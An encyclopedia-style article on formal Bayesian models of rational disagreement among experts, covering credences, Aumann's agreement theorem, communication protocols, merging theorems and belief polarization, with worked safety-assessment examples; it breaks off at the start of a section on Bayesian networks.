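# Formal models of rational disagreement among experts, and their use when evaluations conflict

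## What a formal model of disagreement contains

Experts who have seen the same evidence often hold different opinions. Two engineers, for example, may review the same test records and disagree about whether a system is safe to run. Formal models of rational disagreement describe mathematically when this can happen without either person reasoning badly, and what each should do on discovering the disagreement. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have built many such models, mostly from probability theory, and the models share a few basic components.

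The most basic part of the model is the credence, a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone who is 80% confident that a bridge will hold has a credence of 0.8 in that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* sets out two core norms for credences that most Bayesians (named after Thomas Bayes) accept. The first is that credences must obey the laws of probability, so a person's credences in a claim and its negation must sum to 1. Someone with credences of 0.75 and 0.30 would be willing to pay $75 for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a bet that pays $100 if it is false. The two bets together cost $105 and pay $100, so this person is certain to lose $5. The second norm, conditionalization, is a rule for responding to new evidence. A person drops every possibility that the evidence rules out and scales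 up the credences in the rest proportionally until they sum to 1.

The credence before this step is the prior, and the credence after it is the posterior. Both terms are relative to a piece of evidence, so the posterior from Monday's test is the prior for Tuesday's.

### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. For a claim H and evidence E, with the upright bar meaning "given", Bayes' theorem is then:

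P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)]

The left side of the equation is the posterior odds. The right side is the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the credence, a ratio below 1 lowers it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves it unchanged. The formula follows from the definition of conditional probability. P(H | E) equals P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E), the same holds for not-H, and dividing one equation by the other cancels P(E). An experimenter who knows how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis therefore doesn't need to know how probable it was overall, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) points out.

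Suppose that a system, such as an AI model or the control software of a chemical plant, may have a dangerous property. An assessor, Ruth, has a prior of 10% that it does. A test then finds nothing. That result has probability 0.2 if the property is present and 0.8 if it is absent, so the likelihood ratio is 1/4. Ruth's odds fall from 1/9 to 1/36, which gives a posterior of 1/37, or 2.7%.

Counting gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such systems, 100 have the property and 900 do not. The test finds nothing in 20 of the 100 and in 720 of the 900. Ruth's system is one of those 740, of which 20, or 2.7%, have the property.

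The test's sensitivity, the probability that it finds a problem when there is one, is 0.8. If it had found a problem, the likelihood ratio would have been 4 and Ruth's posterior 31%, so the property would still have been less likely than not. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, works through a similar medical case. A disease affects 2.5% of people, and a blood test gives the wrong result for 5% of those who have it and 5% of those who don't. A patient who tests positive has only about a 33% chance of being ill. Anyone who concludes from the positive result that the patient is probably ill ignores how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base rate fallacy.

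### Where two experts can part

A second assessor, Karl, sees the same "nothing found" result as Ruth. He can reach a different conclusion from hers in six ways.

| Source of the difference | What Karl holds | Where he ends up (Ruth: 2.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | He started at 50% | 20% |
| Likelihoods | The test misses the property 40% of the time, twice as often as Ruth thinks | 5.3% |
| Background assumptions | There is an even chance that the test cannot detect the property at all | 6.5% |
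| Private information | He has run a second, independent test, which also found nothing | 0.7% |
| Meaning of the claim | "Dangerous" covers more than Ruth has in mind | A figure for a different claim |
| Costs of error | Running a dangerous system is far worse than Ruth thinks | 2.7%, but a different decision |

Karl's odds were nine times Ruth's before the test and still are afterwards, because both of them multiplied their odds by 1/4. When people agree on the likelihoods, any remaining disagreement comes from their priors, which are what they believed before the result came in. Bayesians are divided on whether Karl was entitled to his prior of 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes subjective Bayesians, who permit any prior that obeys the laws of probability, and objective Bayesians, who also require freedom from bias, usually by spreading credence evenly over the possibilities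 unless there is a reason not to. If the only possibilities are "present" and "absent", an even spread gives Karl's 50%. A finer division into kinds of danger would give a different number, which is part of the reason the rule is controversial.

If Karl has seen more bad systems in his career than Ruth has in hers, then according to an argument in *The Complexity of Agreement*, their apparent difference in priors is really a difference in posteriors, which they reached from the same prior through different experience. Robert Aumann's 1976 theorem on agreement depends on such a common prior, the assumption that two people would hold the same credences if they had the same information. This is a strong assumption because, as the same paper observes, the two people would have to share prior probabilities even for every way of parsing an ambiguous sentence.

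Disputes over likelihoods seem easier to resolve than disputes over priors. People with different priors can still agree on how strongly a hypothesis predicts a result if they know how often such results occur when the hypothesis is true, and scientists often design experiments so that they can learn this. For a new kind of system, though, there may be no confirmed cases in which to count the test's misses, so the 0.2 miss rate would itself be a judgment.

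That judgment depends on background assumptions, which are beliefs about something other than the claim itself that affect what the evidence shows. Karl's 6.5% depends on an assumption about the test. He accepts Ruth's 0.2 probability of finding nothing when the property is present, provided the test works as intended. But he thinks it just as likely that the test cannot detect the property, in which case it would find nothing 80% of the time whether or not the property was there. Averaging 0.2 and 0.8 gives him a 0.5 probability of finding nothing if the property is present. His likelihood ratio is therefore 0.5/0.8, which lowers his credence only from 10% to 6.5%.

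Background assumptions can even lead two people to move their credences in opposite directions on the same evidence, which is called contrary updating. *Polarization and Disagreement* (Henderson, 2026) describes two imaginary detectives with a handwritten letter from a crime scene. Alice thinks the cramped writing is more typical of suspect A and Bob thinks it is more typical of suspect B, so the letter makes her surer of A's guilt and him less sure. If Karl believed that systems with the property tend to behave unusually well under test, he might give "nothing found" a probability of 0.9 if the property is present and 0.8 if it is absent. The result that reassured Ruth would then raise his credence from 10% to 11%.

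Private information is simpler in theory. Karl's second test multiplies his odds by another 1/4, and once he shows Ruth the result, she can do the same. In practice, private information is hard to separate from assumptions. *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication* (2022), which deals with expert witnesses in court, divides the background information of a fact finder and an expert into what only the fact finder has, what only the expert has, and what they share. It warns that an expert's "information" means whatever the expert completely believes, including the modelling assumptions that made the calculation possible. Nobody else has to accept those assumptions. Ruth will take Karl's test log as fact, but she may not share his conviction that the test is unsound.

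In the last two rows of the table, Ruth and Karl do not have different credences in the same claim. Suppose Ruth uses "dangerous" to mean that the system does harm in ordinary use, and Karl uses it to mean that a determined user could get the system to do harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), two people disagree in the most straightforward sense when they take different attitudes to the same proposition. Ruth's 2.7% and Karl's 30% would be credences in two different propositions, so both could be right, and further evidence might never bring their figures together.

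A model also needs the loss from each kind of error, because a credence alone does not settle what to do. If holding back a safe system counts as a loss of 1, and the odds that the system is dangerous are 1 to 36, running it has the lower expected loss as long as the loss from running a dangerous system is less than 36. If Ruth puts that loss at 20 and Karl puts it at 100, she runs the system and he holds it back, even though they agree about every fact. They can't avoid the choice by suspending judgment. In the encyclopedia's example, a doctor's colleagues think surgery and medication are equally good. She can decline to believe that either is better, but she is not operating while she deliberates.

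This matters for evaluation conflicts, in which two assessments of the same thing reach, or appear to reach, incompatible conclusions. The conflict may be only apparent when, for example, the assessments use "dangerous" in two different senses. Readers can seldom tell from the published figures which source of disagreement is responsible. Karl's 6.5% is consistent with his doubts about the test, but equally consistent with a prior of 22% and no doubts at all.

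### Sharing data and sharing opinions

Karl can therefore tell Ruth either what he observed or what he concluded. *Learning from Experts* (2008) describes the Bayesian treatment of expert advice as one in which the listener gets a probability and cannot recover the evidence behind it. This can lose a lot of information. Suppose Ruth is still at 10% and has seen no test, and Karl tells her that his credence is 2.7%. He may have started at 10%, as she did, and seen one clean test, or started at 31% and seen two clean tests. If he gave her the results instead, she would end at 2.7% in the first case and 0.7% in the second.

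In *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, Mulligan proposes treating another person's stated credence as evidence, even if it is a bare opinion. Ruth estimates how probable it is that Karl would say "2.7%" if the property were present, and how probable if it were absent, then multiplies her odds by the ratio of the first probability to the second. If Karl were infallible and said "0", her credence would drop to 0. Otherwise, she must judge his ability and biases, which Mulligan concedes may be a lot of work.

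Ruth also needs to know where Karl's opinion came from. If both have seen the same test and she treats his 2.7% as new evidence with a factor of 1/4, she will count that test twice and fall to 0.7%. In an example from Mulligan, three professional gamblers pick winning horses equally often, but two judge by how the horses look in the morning and the third uses a mathematical system built on past data. The two who share a method tend to win together, so agreement between them should count for less than agreement between either of them and the third.

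Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, separates two things a person might defer to in an adviser: her information and her judgment, meaning the way she forms opinions from that information. A weather forecaster lacks information if she doesn't know that someone has been seeding the clouds, and lacks judgment if she is drunk. Sharing data fixes only a lack of information. Once Ruth and Karl have exchanged all their records, any remaining difference comes from how they interpret them, so it then matters how good each one's judgment is.

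An epistemic peer is someone as well informed and as competent on a question as oneself. Exact equals are rare, as Mulligan notes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does not require them. One person may have more background knowledge and the other more time, provided that the advantages balance out. The entry distinguishes being equally likely to be right when two people disagree from being equally likely to judge a question correctly before their answers are compared. Danny and Janice meet the first standard. They do the same mathematics homework, and when their answers have differed, each has been right 40% of the time and both have been wrong in the remaining 20%, so Danny should expect the same odds the next time they disagree. The second standard is illustrated by someone who is very confident that global warming is happening and thinks an acquaintance, Taylor, is just as likely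 as he is to judge the question correctly. If Taylor turned out to deny it, he would think there was a 95% chance that he was right and she was wrong, so he regards her as an equal only as long as she agrees with him. An assessor can sincerely call a colleague a peer in this second sense and still expect the colleague to be the one who is wrong when they disagree.

### Describing experts and advising them

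Rescorla (2025), in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, lists three uses for a model of this kind: evaluating how an ideally rational agent would proceed, guiding one's own reasoning, and describing how inference actually proceeds. The first two are prescriptive because they concern how people should reason. The third is descriptive and aims to explain what experts in fact do. Rescorla also recounts that the Bayesian framework began as a prescriptive one and that cognitive scientists later adopted it as a descriptive one.

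Different evidence bears on a model's use as a description of how people reason and its use as advice. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that when people estimate a quantity, such as the distance from New York to Boston, their answers shift towards a random number they were shown beforehand. This is evidence against Bayes' theorem as a description of how people estimate distances, but not as advice about how to estimate them.

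Much work on disagreement starts with a pattern of opinion that looks suspicious, such as two experts being further apart after a test than before it, and finds priors and likelihoods with which two flawless Bayesians would produce the same pattern. This is an existence proof. It refutes the claim that the pattern alone shows bad reasoning, but it does not show that the actual experts reasoned that way, and such a proof is easy to construct. Suppose Karl announces 60% after the clean result. With Ruth's likelihoods, a prior of 86% would produce that figure, and some prior can be found for any figure strictly between 0 and 1. The reconstruction becomes informative only when there is an independent record of what Karl believed beforehand. If his notes from the previous week record a prior of 10% and the same likelihoods as Ruth's, then either he made a mistake or he knows something that he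 has not told her.

Psychologists have a rival explanation for the same patterns, which is that people process evidence to reach the conclusion they want. Henderson, who is sympathetic to the Bayesian account, says that disagreement sometimes has irrational causes, though it need not.

Suppose, finally, that Karl did start at 86% and updated correctly. He responded rationally to the test, but his opinion may still be irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man whose bias has convinced him that Japan is a totalitarian state. He sees film of Japanese police beating protesters and remains just as confident. His response is reasonable, because nothing in the film should have made him less sure, but his belief is as badly founded as before. A subjective Bayesian accepts a prior of 86% as long as it obeys the laws of probability. A critic who thinks Karl should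 not have started at 86% needs a further standard for priors, and Bayesians have not agreed on one.

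## When rational experts must end up agreeing

Suppose Bayesians agreed on a standard for priors that was strict enough to give every expert the same one. Ruth and Karl could then hold different credences only because they had seen different evidence. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Ruth and Karl would therefore have to agree if their credences were common knowledge, even if neither knew what evidence the other had seen.

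The theorem is more useful for diagnosing disagreements than for describing how experts behave, since colleagues often tell each other their opinions and go on disagreeing. When two experts knowingly disagree, at least one of the theorem's assumptions must fail to hold for them, and much of the later work has tried to identify which.

### The partition model

Aumann's model starts with a list of states, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. Exactly one of them is true. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which a system is dangerous. Each person's information divides the states into non-overlapping groups, called the person's partition. Ruth learns which of her groups contains the true state, but she cannot tell the states within that group apart. Her posterior for an event is the fraction of the group's prior probability that belongs to states in the event.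 The model also assumes that each person knows the other's partition, though not which group the other has learned contains the true state.

We can find what is common knowledge by starting with Ruth's group and adding every group of Karl's that overlaps it. We then add every group of Ruth's that overlaps any of those, and continue until there is nothing left to add. The resulting set, M, is the smallest set for which both people know that it contains the true state, both know that both know this, and so on.

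To complete the proof, suppose it is common knowledge that Ruth's credence is *a* and Karl's is *b*. Ruth's credence must then be *a* in every one of her groups inside M, because otherwise someone along the chain would have to allow for a different figure. The event therefore takes up a share *a* of each of these groups, and since they make up all of M, it takes up a share *a* of M. Karl's groups also make up all of M, so by the same reasoning the event takes up a share *b* of M. Under a common prior the event has only one share of M, so *a* equals *b*.

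A school works the same way if every pupil belongs to exactly one class and exactly one sports team. If every class is 40% girls, the whole school is 40% girls, so the teams cannot all be 50% girls.

### Reaching agreement by exchanging opinions

The theorem applies to people whose opinions are already common knowledge. It does not describe how opinions become common knowledge, and knowing each other's opinions is not enough for it to apply.

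Suppose that a system is in one of nine equally likely states and is dangerous only in states 3 and 4. Ruth's test shows her whether the state is in {1,2,3}, {4,5,6} or {7,8,9}. Karl's test shows him whether it is in {1,2,3,4}, {5,6,7,8} or {9}. The true state is 1, so the system is safe. Ruth has narrowed the possibilities to three states, one of them dangerous, so her credence that the system is dangerous is 1/3. Karl has narrowed them to four, two of them dangerous, so his is 1/2.

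Ruth and Karl can each work out the other's credence before either has spoken, and they still disagree. Ruth knows that Karl must be looking at {1,2,3,4}. Karl does not know whether Ruth is looking at {1,2,3} or {4,5,6}, but her credence would be 1/3 in both cases. However, their opinions are not common knowledge, because Karl doesn't know that Ruth knows his credence. He can't rule out state 4, where Ruth would be looking at {4,5,6}. She would then think it possible that Karl was looking at {5,6,7,8} and that his credence was 0.

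Now let them take turns to announce their credences.

| Announcement | What it reveals | States left open |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth: 1/3 | Not 7, 8 or 9, where she would have announced 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Karl: 1/2 | Not 5 or 6, where he would have announced 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Ruth: 1/3 | Not 4, where she would now have announced 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Karl: 1/3 | Nothing further | 1 to 3 |

Ruth's second announcement changes Karl's mind even though it repeats her first. After Karl announces 1/2, everyone knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4. If it were 4, Ruth would now be certain of danger, because 4 is the only state in {4,5,6} that is still possible. Because she stays at 1/3, Karl learns that the state isn't 4 and moves to 1/3 as well.

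Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982) proved in *We Can't Disagree Forever* that an exchange of this kind always ends in agreement when the two people share a prior and their partitions are finite. They also showed that, for any number *n*, there is an example in which the two repeat the same conflicting credences for *n* − 1 steps and agree only at step *n*. An observer who sees two assessors restate their positions several times therefore can't conclude from this alone that they are ignoring each other.

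Agreement reached in this way can still leave information unused. Suppose that a system is dangerous if and only if its two components come from different versions, and that each component is equally likely to be old or new, independently of the other. Ruth has inspected one component and Karl the other. Whatever each of them found, their credence in danger is 1/2. They already agree, so announcing their credences changes nothing, although they would know whether the system was dangerous if they told each other what they found.

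Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare and that, with probability 1, exchanging credences leads in one step to the posterior the two people would have reached by exchanging the information itself. A small change to the example shows why. If the first component is new with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.7, Ruth's credence in danger is 30% when she has seen a new component and 70% when she has seen an old one. Karl can now infer what she saw, provided she states her credence exactly. If they reported only "moderate risk" for anything between 25% and 75%, he would again learn nothing from her report.

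### How much communication agreement needs

Scott Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* proves that two people with a common prior can approximately agree without exchanging an impractical number of messages. They can bring their credences within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, by exchanging on the order of 1/(δε²) messages. For a gap of at most 0.1 in 90% of cases, that is on the order of 1,000 messages. Two bits per message are enough. The bound does not depend on how much each person knows, so it is the same for a page of test results and a whole archive. By contrast, two people who want to compute an arbitrary function of their combined records, even roughly, may need to exchange about as many bits as the records contain.

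Bayesians who take turns announcing their estimates can't keep disagreeing widely, because their average error shrinks each time they do. Suppose Karl has just heard Ruth's estimate and announces his own. Because his takes hers into account, its average squared error is lower than hers by exactly the average squared difference between the two estimates. If they still differ by more than ε with probability greater than δ, the error falls by more than δε² in that round. The error can't start above 1 or fall below 0, so there can be no more than 1/(δε²) such rounds.

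Limits on computing power are a more serious obstacle. Aaronson gave a procedure with which people under such limits could imitate the Bayesian exchange so well that no referee could tell the difference. Its running time does not depend on the amount of evidence, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which he concedes is impractical.

The same paper uses a result of the economist Robin Hanson to show how much Bayesian conversations differ from ordinary ones. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. Most people in Alice's place would expect Bob to move a little, perhaps to 10% or 15%. But if both are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect his new estimate to be 90% on average. He may know something that takes his estimate to 85% or 95%, but she can't predict whether it will be above or below hers. If an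 expert can predict that a colleague's estimate will stay below her own, the theorem does not describe their conversation.

### Protocols that need a track record

Since 2024 several groups have looked for ways to reach agreement without assuming perfect Bayesians. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) considers a doctor and a predictive model that discuss one patient a day. They take turns giving predictions until the two are close enough, then learn the outcome. Instead of a shared prior, the paper requires only that each party's predictions be calibrated given the other's previous prediction. For example, on the days when the model predicted 30% just after the doctor predicted 60%, the outcome must have occurred 30% of the time. The same must hold for every other pair of numbers and for the doctor's predictions.

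If both parties meet this calibration condition over a long enough run of days, their predictions come within ε of each other on all but a fraction δ of the days, after at most 1/(δε²) rounds. This matches Aaronson's bound but requires much weaker assumptions. On those days the final predictions also have a lower squared error than either party's first ones. When the doctor and the model exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities, 1/(δε) rounds are enough. With ε and δ both at 0.1, the limit falls from 1,000 rounds to 100. Bayesians with a correct prior meet the calibration condition automatically, so the original setting is a special case.

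Experts can check and learn calibration, unlike a common prior, but only if they find out the outcomes. A doctor finds out within weeks whether many of her patients recovered, whereas an assessor of rare and severe failures may work for years without a single confirmed case. The guarantee also concerns a long series of cases, so it doesn't imply that Ruth and Karl will agree about the one system in front of them, unless they are Bayesians with a shared prior.

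In *Collaborative Prediction* (2025), the parties learn only from their own data and exchange only predictions, and the amount of communication does not depend on how many variables the data contain. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) extends approximate agreement to any number of agents and questions. It drops the assumption of a common prior on the grounds that AI systems will not start with the same priors as every person they deal with.

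Agreement also doesn't show that a decision is good. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) construct cases in which two people with different observations must help a third choose an action. The two agree at once on which action is best, but that action earns very little. If the best possible conversation takes *c* bits, the agreed action may earn no more than 2^(−c/2), on a scale where the highest reward is 1, or about 0.03 for a conversation of 10 bits.

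Further discussion could upset such agreement. If the two people keep talking until their agreement can no longer change, they are guaranteed a reward of at least 2^(−c/2), but this can take very long. In some cases the number of rounds grows in proportion to the number of possible observations, even though with 1,000 possible observations either person could name theirs in 10 bits. Bedaywi and colleagues therefore recommend designing the conversation around the decision, and they give an efficient method for finding a useful protocol whenever a short one exists. Ruth and Karl's two components show the same problem on a small scale, because people who compare conclusions can agree perfectly without sharing the evidence that matters.

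### Shared evidence without end

The results so far concern people with different evidence. A second family of theorems concerns people who have different priors but see the same evidence. The hope is that their opinions will converge if they see enough of it.

For example, Ruth and Karl started at 10% and 50%. If the tests' errors are independent, four clean results bring her down to 0.04% and him to 0.4%, which shrinks the gap between them from 40 percentage points to about a third of a point. But Karl's odds are still nine times Ruth's, so if running a dangerous system is 1,000 times as bad as holding back a safe one, she runs it and he does not.

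David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem of this kind in 1962, which Nielsen and Stewart restate in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*. Two people must see the same growing body of evidence, and in the limit that evidence must settle every question they have opinions about. The first person's prior must also be absolutely continuous with respect to the second's, meaning that whenever the second person gives something a probability of zero, the first does too. The first person then gives probability 1 to their opinions merging, which means that the largest gap between their credences, over all claims, shrinks towards zero.

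This means the second person must not have ruled out anything the first considers possible. Updating on evidence multiplies a prior probability, so a probability of zero stays at zero. If Karl gave no credence to some kind of fault that Ruth thought possible, evidence could convince her of it but not him. The size of the initial difference matters little. Nielsen and Stewart point out that credences of 0.99 and 0.01 do not prevent merging, whereas credences of 0.000001 and 0 can.

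Nielsen and Stewart then ask what happens when the condition holds only in part. Any prior P splits, relative to another prior Q, into a part that is absolutely continuous with respect to Q and a part that puts all its weight on events to which Q gives probability zero. Let δ now be the weight of the first part. Under their Consensus-or-Polarization Law, a person with prior P must give probability δ to merging with Q and probability 1 − δ to polarizing in the limit, where the largest gap between their credences approaches 1. These are the only outcomes with positive probability, so it is incoherent to expect the gap to settle at 0.6 or to swing back and forth for ever. The proof treats P as a random choice between the two parts, with probability δ of choosing the first. If the first part is chosen, Blackwell and Dubins's theorem applies. If the second is chosen, the two people become certain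 of opposite things and no further evidence can change their minds.

Suppose that a component fails at some fixed rate, and that Ruth spreads her credence evenly over all rates from 0 to 100%. Karl puts half of his credence on the manufacturer's figure of exactly 1% and spreads the other half as Ruth does. Ruth gives zero credence to "exactly 1%", since it is one point among infinitely many. Karl's δ is therefore one half, and he must think it as likely as not that the two of them will polarize. Ruth is certain that they will merge, because Karl has ruled out nothing to which she gives positive credence. If the rate is 1%, Karl's credence in that exact figure approaches 1 while Ruth's stays at 0. But both will come to expect about one failure in the next hundred trials, so their polarization would make no difference to an engineer. The law does not distinguish this failure of absolute continuity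 from others that may matter more.

Nielsen and Stewart argue that rationality doesn't require experts to meet this condition, because there is no privileged prior with which everyone's should be continuous, and because people with infinitely many possibilities to consider can't avoid giving zero probability to some of them. The philosopher John Earman suggested that a scientific community might consist of people who rule out the same things. Nielsen and Stewart reply that this would make the condition true of scientific communities by definition, so it wouldn't be evidence that real researchers meet it. They also stress that the theorem concerns what a person expects. The philosopher Clark Glymour made the same complaint about proofs that Bayesians converge to the truth, which show only that Bayesians are certain they will. Merging theorems also don't apply to any finite stretch of evidence,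 during which even ideal Bayesians can come to disagree more.

The economists Daron Acemoglu, Victor Chernozhukov and Muhamet Yildiz identified an obstacle that evaluators are more likely to meet. They showed that people who are uncertain how to interpret the signals they receive may never agree, even after infinitely many shared signals. Suppose Ruth and Karl both start with a credence of 10% that a system is dangerous, and over a very long record a monitoring tool flags 30% of its runs as suspicious. If they knew how often the tool flags dangerous systems and how often it flags safe ones, they could tell from the record which kind this is. But they are uncertain about those rates, and Ruth thinks a rate of 30% is four times as probable for a dangerous system as for a safe one, while Karl thinks the reverse. Her credence ends near 31% and his near 2.7%.

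A million more runs would not help, because both already know the rate. The whole record counts as a single piece of evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 4 for Ruth and 1/4 for Karl. This is consistent with Blackwell and Dubins, because their predictions about future flags do merge. Ruth and Karl still disagree about whether the system is dangerous, and they cannot settle that from the flags alone, so the evidence does not meet the theorem's condition. They need a different kind of evidence, such as the tool's record on systems already known to be dangerous.

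### Near-misses in knowledge and reasoning

Aumann's theorem also has demanding conditions. Common knowledge seems the most demanding, since in a real meeting someone may not have been listening. But a weaker condition still guarantees approximate agreement. Pacuit (2025), in *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures*, describes common *p*-belief, in which everyone gives a claim at least probability *p*, everyone gives at least *p* to everyone's doing so, and so on. If people's posteriors are common *p*-belief among them, with *p* close to 1, the posteriors must be close to each other. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) gives a similar bound for two people who each know only a range containing the other's credence. How far they can disagree depends on the widths of the two ranges and on how far the situation falls short of common knowledge.

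Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, finds that Aumann's proof also relies on four assumptions that the theorem's usual statement leaves out. These include common knowledge of which prior the two people share, and common knowledge that each of them updates by conditionalization. So rationality alone does not guarantee that Ruth and Karl will agree. If Karl suspects that Ruth has misapplied Bayes' theorem, he has a reason to doubt her number, even if she made no mistake.

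Geanakoplos (1989) shows that people who process information imperfectly still can't agree to disagree as long as they never exclude the true state and their errors satisfy a further condition that he calls balance. This covers some people whose information does not form a partition, for instance because they fail to draw conclusions from what did not happen. Overconfidence, however, can allow such disagreement. In an example from *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026), it is common certainty that Alice gives an event probability 1 and Bob gives it probability 0. Alice's information leaves two states open and Bob's leaves three, but each is certain of one particular state.

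### The dispute over common priors

Most criticism of the theorem has focused on the common prior. The economist Stephen Morris argued that the ordinary idea of rationality does not require it. Economists allow people's tastes to differ without calling anyone irrational, and if probabilities are personal too, it is odd to insist that everyone start from the same ones.

Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson take the other side in *Are Disagreements Honest?*. In the passage quoted by Econlib (2015), they write that, according to well-known theory, honest disagreement is impossible because another person's opinion provides "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". They acknowledge that Aumann's result needed many strong assumptions. To defend a common prior, they trace differences between people back beyond careers like Karl's and, Aaronson reports, as far as conception, when only genes are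 left to explain why two people differ. If someone knows that different genes would have given her the opposite opinion, she has a reason to trust her own less. Hanson has argued elsewhere that to keep an unusual prior, a person must believe that whatever gave it to her was a better guide than whatever gave other people theirs.

The argument is weakest at the beginning of the chain, because it needs an early stage at which a person already has credences, including credences about where priors come from. A subjective Bayesian can reply that no such stage exists, since an infant has no opinions about safety tests and a first opinion must come from somewhere. But the argument still works well against the differences that experts usually have, which come from experience that they can describe to each other. If Karl has no such experience, he should wonder why he prefers his own starting point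 to Ruth's.

Ziv Hellman proved in 2013 that if two people's priors are close, by a suitable measure, then their posteriors must also be close whenever those posteriors are common knowledge.

### When public information is not an event

Even a common prior is not always enough to guarantee agreement. Aumann's model treats information as an event that rules out some states and leaves the rest. Many reports do not have this form. A panel may announce that one scenario is at least twice as likely as another, or that the data fit two models equally well. In *Inertial Updating with General Information*, Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2026) study people who understand such a report but cannot apply Bayes' theorem because they have no idea how likely they were to receive it. Dominiak and colleagues assume that these people accept the report and adopt the credences closest to their prior among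 those consistent with it.

For simple reports this works much like ordinary updating. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a 50% chance of no improvement, 30% of partial improvement and 20% of complete improvement. If she then learns that 80% of similar patients improved, she moves to 20%, 48% and 32%, which keeps the ratio of partial to complete improvement the same. The "closest" credences can be measured in many ways, and Dominiak and colleagues count a measure as Bayesian if it preserves proportions in this way. All Bayesian measures give the same answer for events, for reports such as "80%", and for ranges such as "between 60% and 70%".

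For other reports they can give different answers. Two policymakers, Alice and Bob, share a prior of 40%, 30% and 30% over three scenarios. A scientific panel reports that the true probabilities are either 30%, 37.5% and 32.5%, or 33.5%, 40.5% and 26%. Alice measures distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure in information theory, and finds the second set slightly closer to the prior. Bob uses another measure of the same Bayesian kind and finds the first set slightly closer. Each adopts the closer set, so they now disagree about every scenario, although they started with the same prior and nobody has private information. They would even accept a bet against each other. In this example their credences differ by at most 6.5 percentage points, and the two sets are almost equally close to the prior by either measure. Disagreement can also arise when the report doesn't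 give a short list of candidates. For example, a report that two scenarios are equally likely can divide people who previously thought one of them more likely.

A defender of Aumann's theorem could object that Alice and Bob should have had credences about what the panel would report in each scenario. Bayes' theorem would then apply, and if they shared those credences too, they would agree. Dominiak and colleagues answer that almost any way of responding to such reports is consistent with Bayes' theorem for some choice of likelihoods, so the theorem alone doesn't determine how Alice and Bob should respond. The objection also assumes that they share a prior over both the scenarios and the panel's behaviour, which is a strong assumption when the report comes from an unfamiliar method. In this model, a panel can avoid the problem by reporting a probability, or a range of probabilities, for a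 single event.

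## How the same evidence can push experts apart

Two people who learn the same fact at the same time can end up disagreeing more than they did before. Bayes' theorem allows this when a certain condition holds, but many psychologists have taken it as a sign of bad reasoning. Ross and Anderson, quoted by Nielsen and Stewart, wrote in 1982 that it stands "in contrast to any normative strategy imaginable" for responding to new evidence.

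Evidence polarizes two people about a claim exactly when its likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower credence and above 1 for the person with the higher credence. Nielsen and Stewart state this as a theorem for any credences strictly between 0 and 1. The theorem applies to a whole archive as well as to a single result.

In their example, two polling experts have credences about which of four candidates will win an election. Candidates 1 and 2 belong to party A, and candidates 3 and 4 to party B.

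| | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 | Candidate 4 | Party A wins | Party A wins, after the primaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 5/12 | 1/3 |
| Expert 2 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 7/12 | 2/3 |

The experts then learn that candidates 1 and 3 have won their parties' primaries. Each expert drops the two losers and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Expert 1 thinks that party A has chosen its weaker candidate and party B its stronger one, whereas Expert 2 thinks that candidate 1 is the strongest of the four. For the claim that party A will win, the news has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 for Expert 1 and about 1.43 for Expert 2. The gap between their probabilities for that claim doubles from 1/6 to 1/3, although neither expert began with an extreme opinion.

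Evidence can also make people disagree about something they had agreed on. Suppose one person gives a claim a credence of 10%, another gives it 90%, and someone is about to toss an unrelated fair coin. Call it a "match" if the coin lands heads and the claim is true, or if it lands tails and the claim is false. Before the toss, both people give a match 50%. If they see heads, there is a match only if the claim is true, so their credences in a match become 10% and 90%. If they see tails, they become 90% and 10%. Either way, they now differ by 80 points. Statisticians who study sets of probabilities call this effect dilation.

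### A second cause of the result

In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) asked what kinds of problem allow contrary updating between people who agree on how the variables are related. They drew each problem as a Bayesian network, a diagram with a point for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those that depend on it directly. For each variable with incoming arrows, a table gives the probability of each value, given the values of the variables that point to it. In their analysis, two people share the diagram and the tables, and may differ only in their credences about variables with no incoming arrows.

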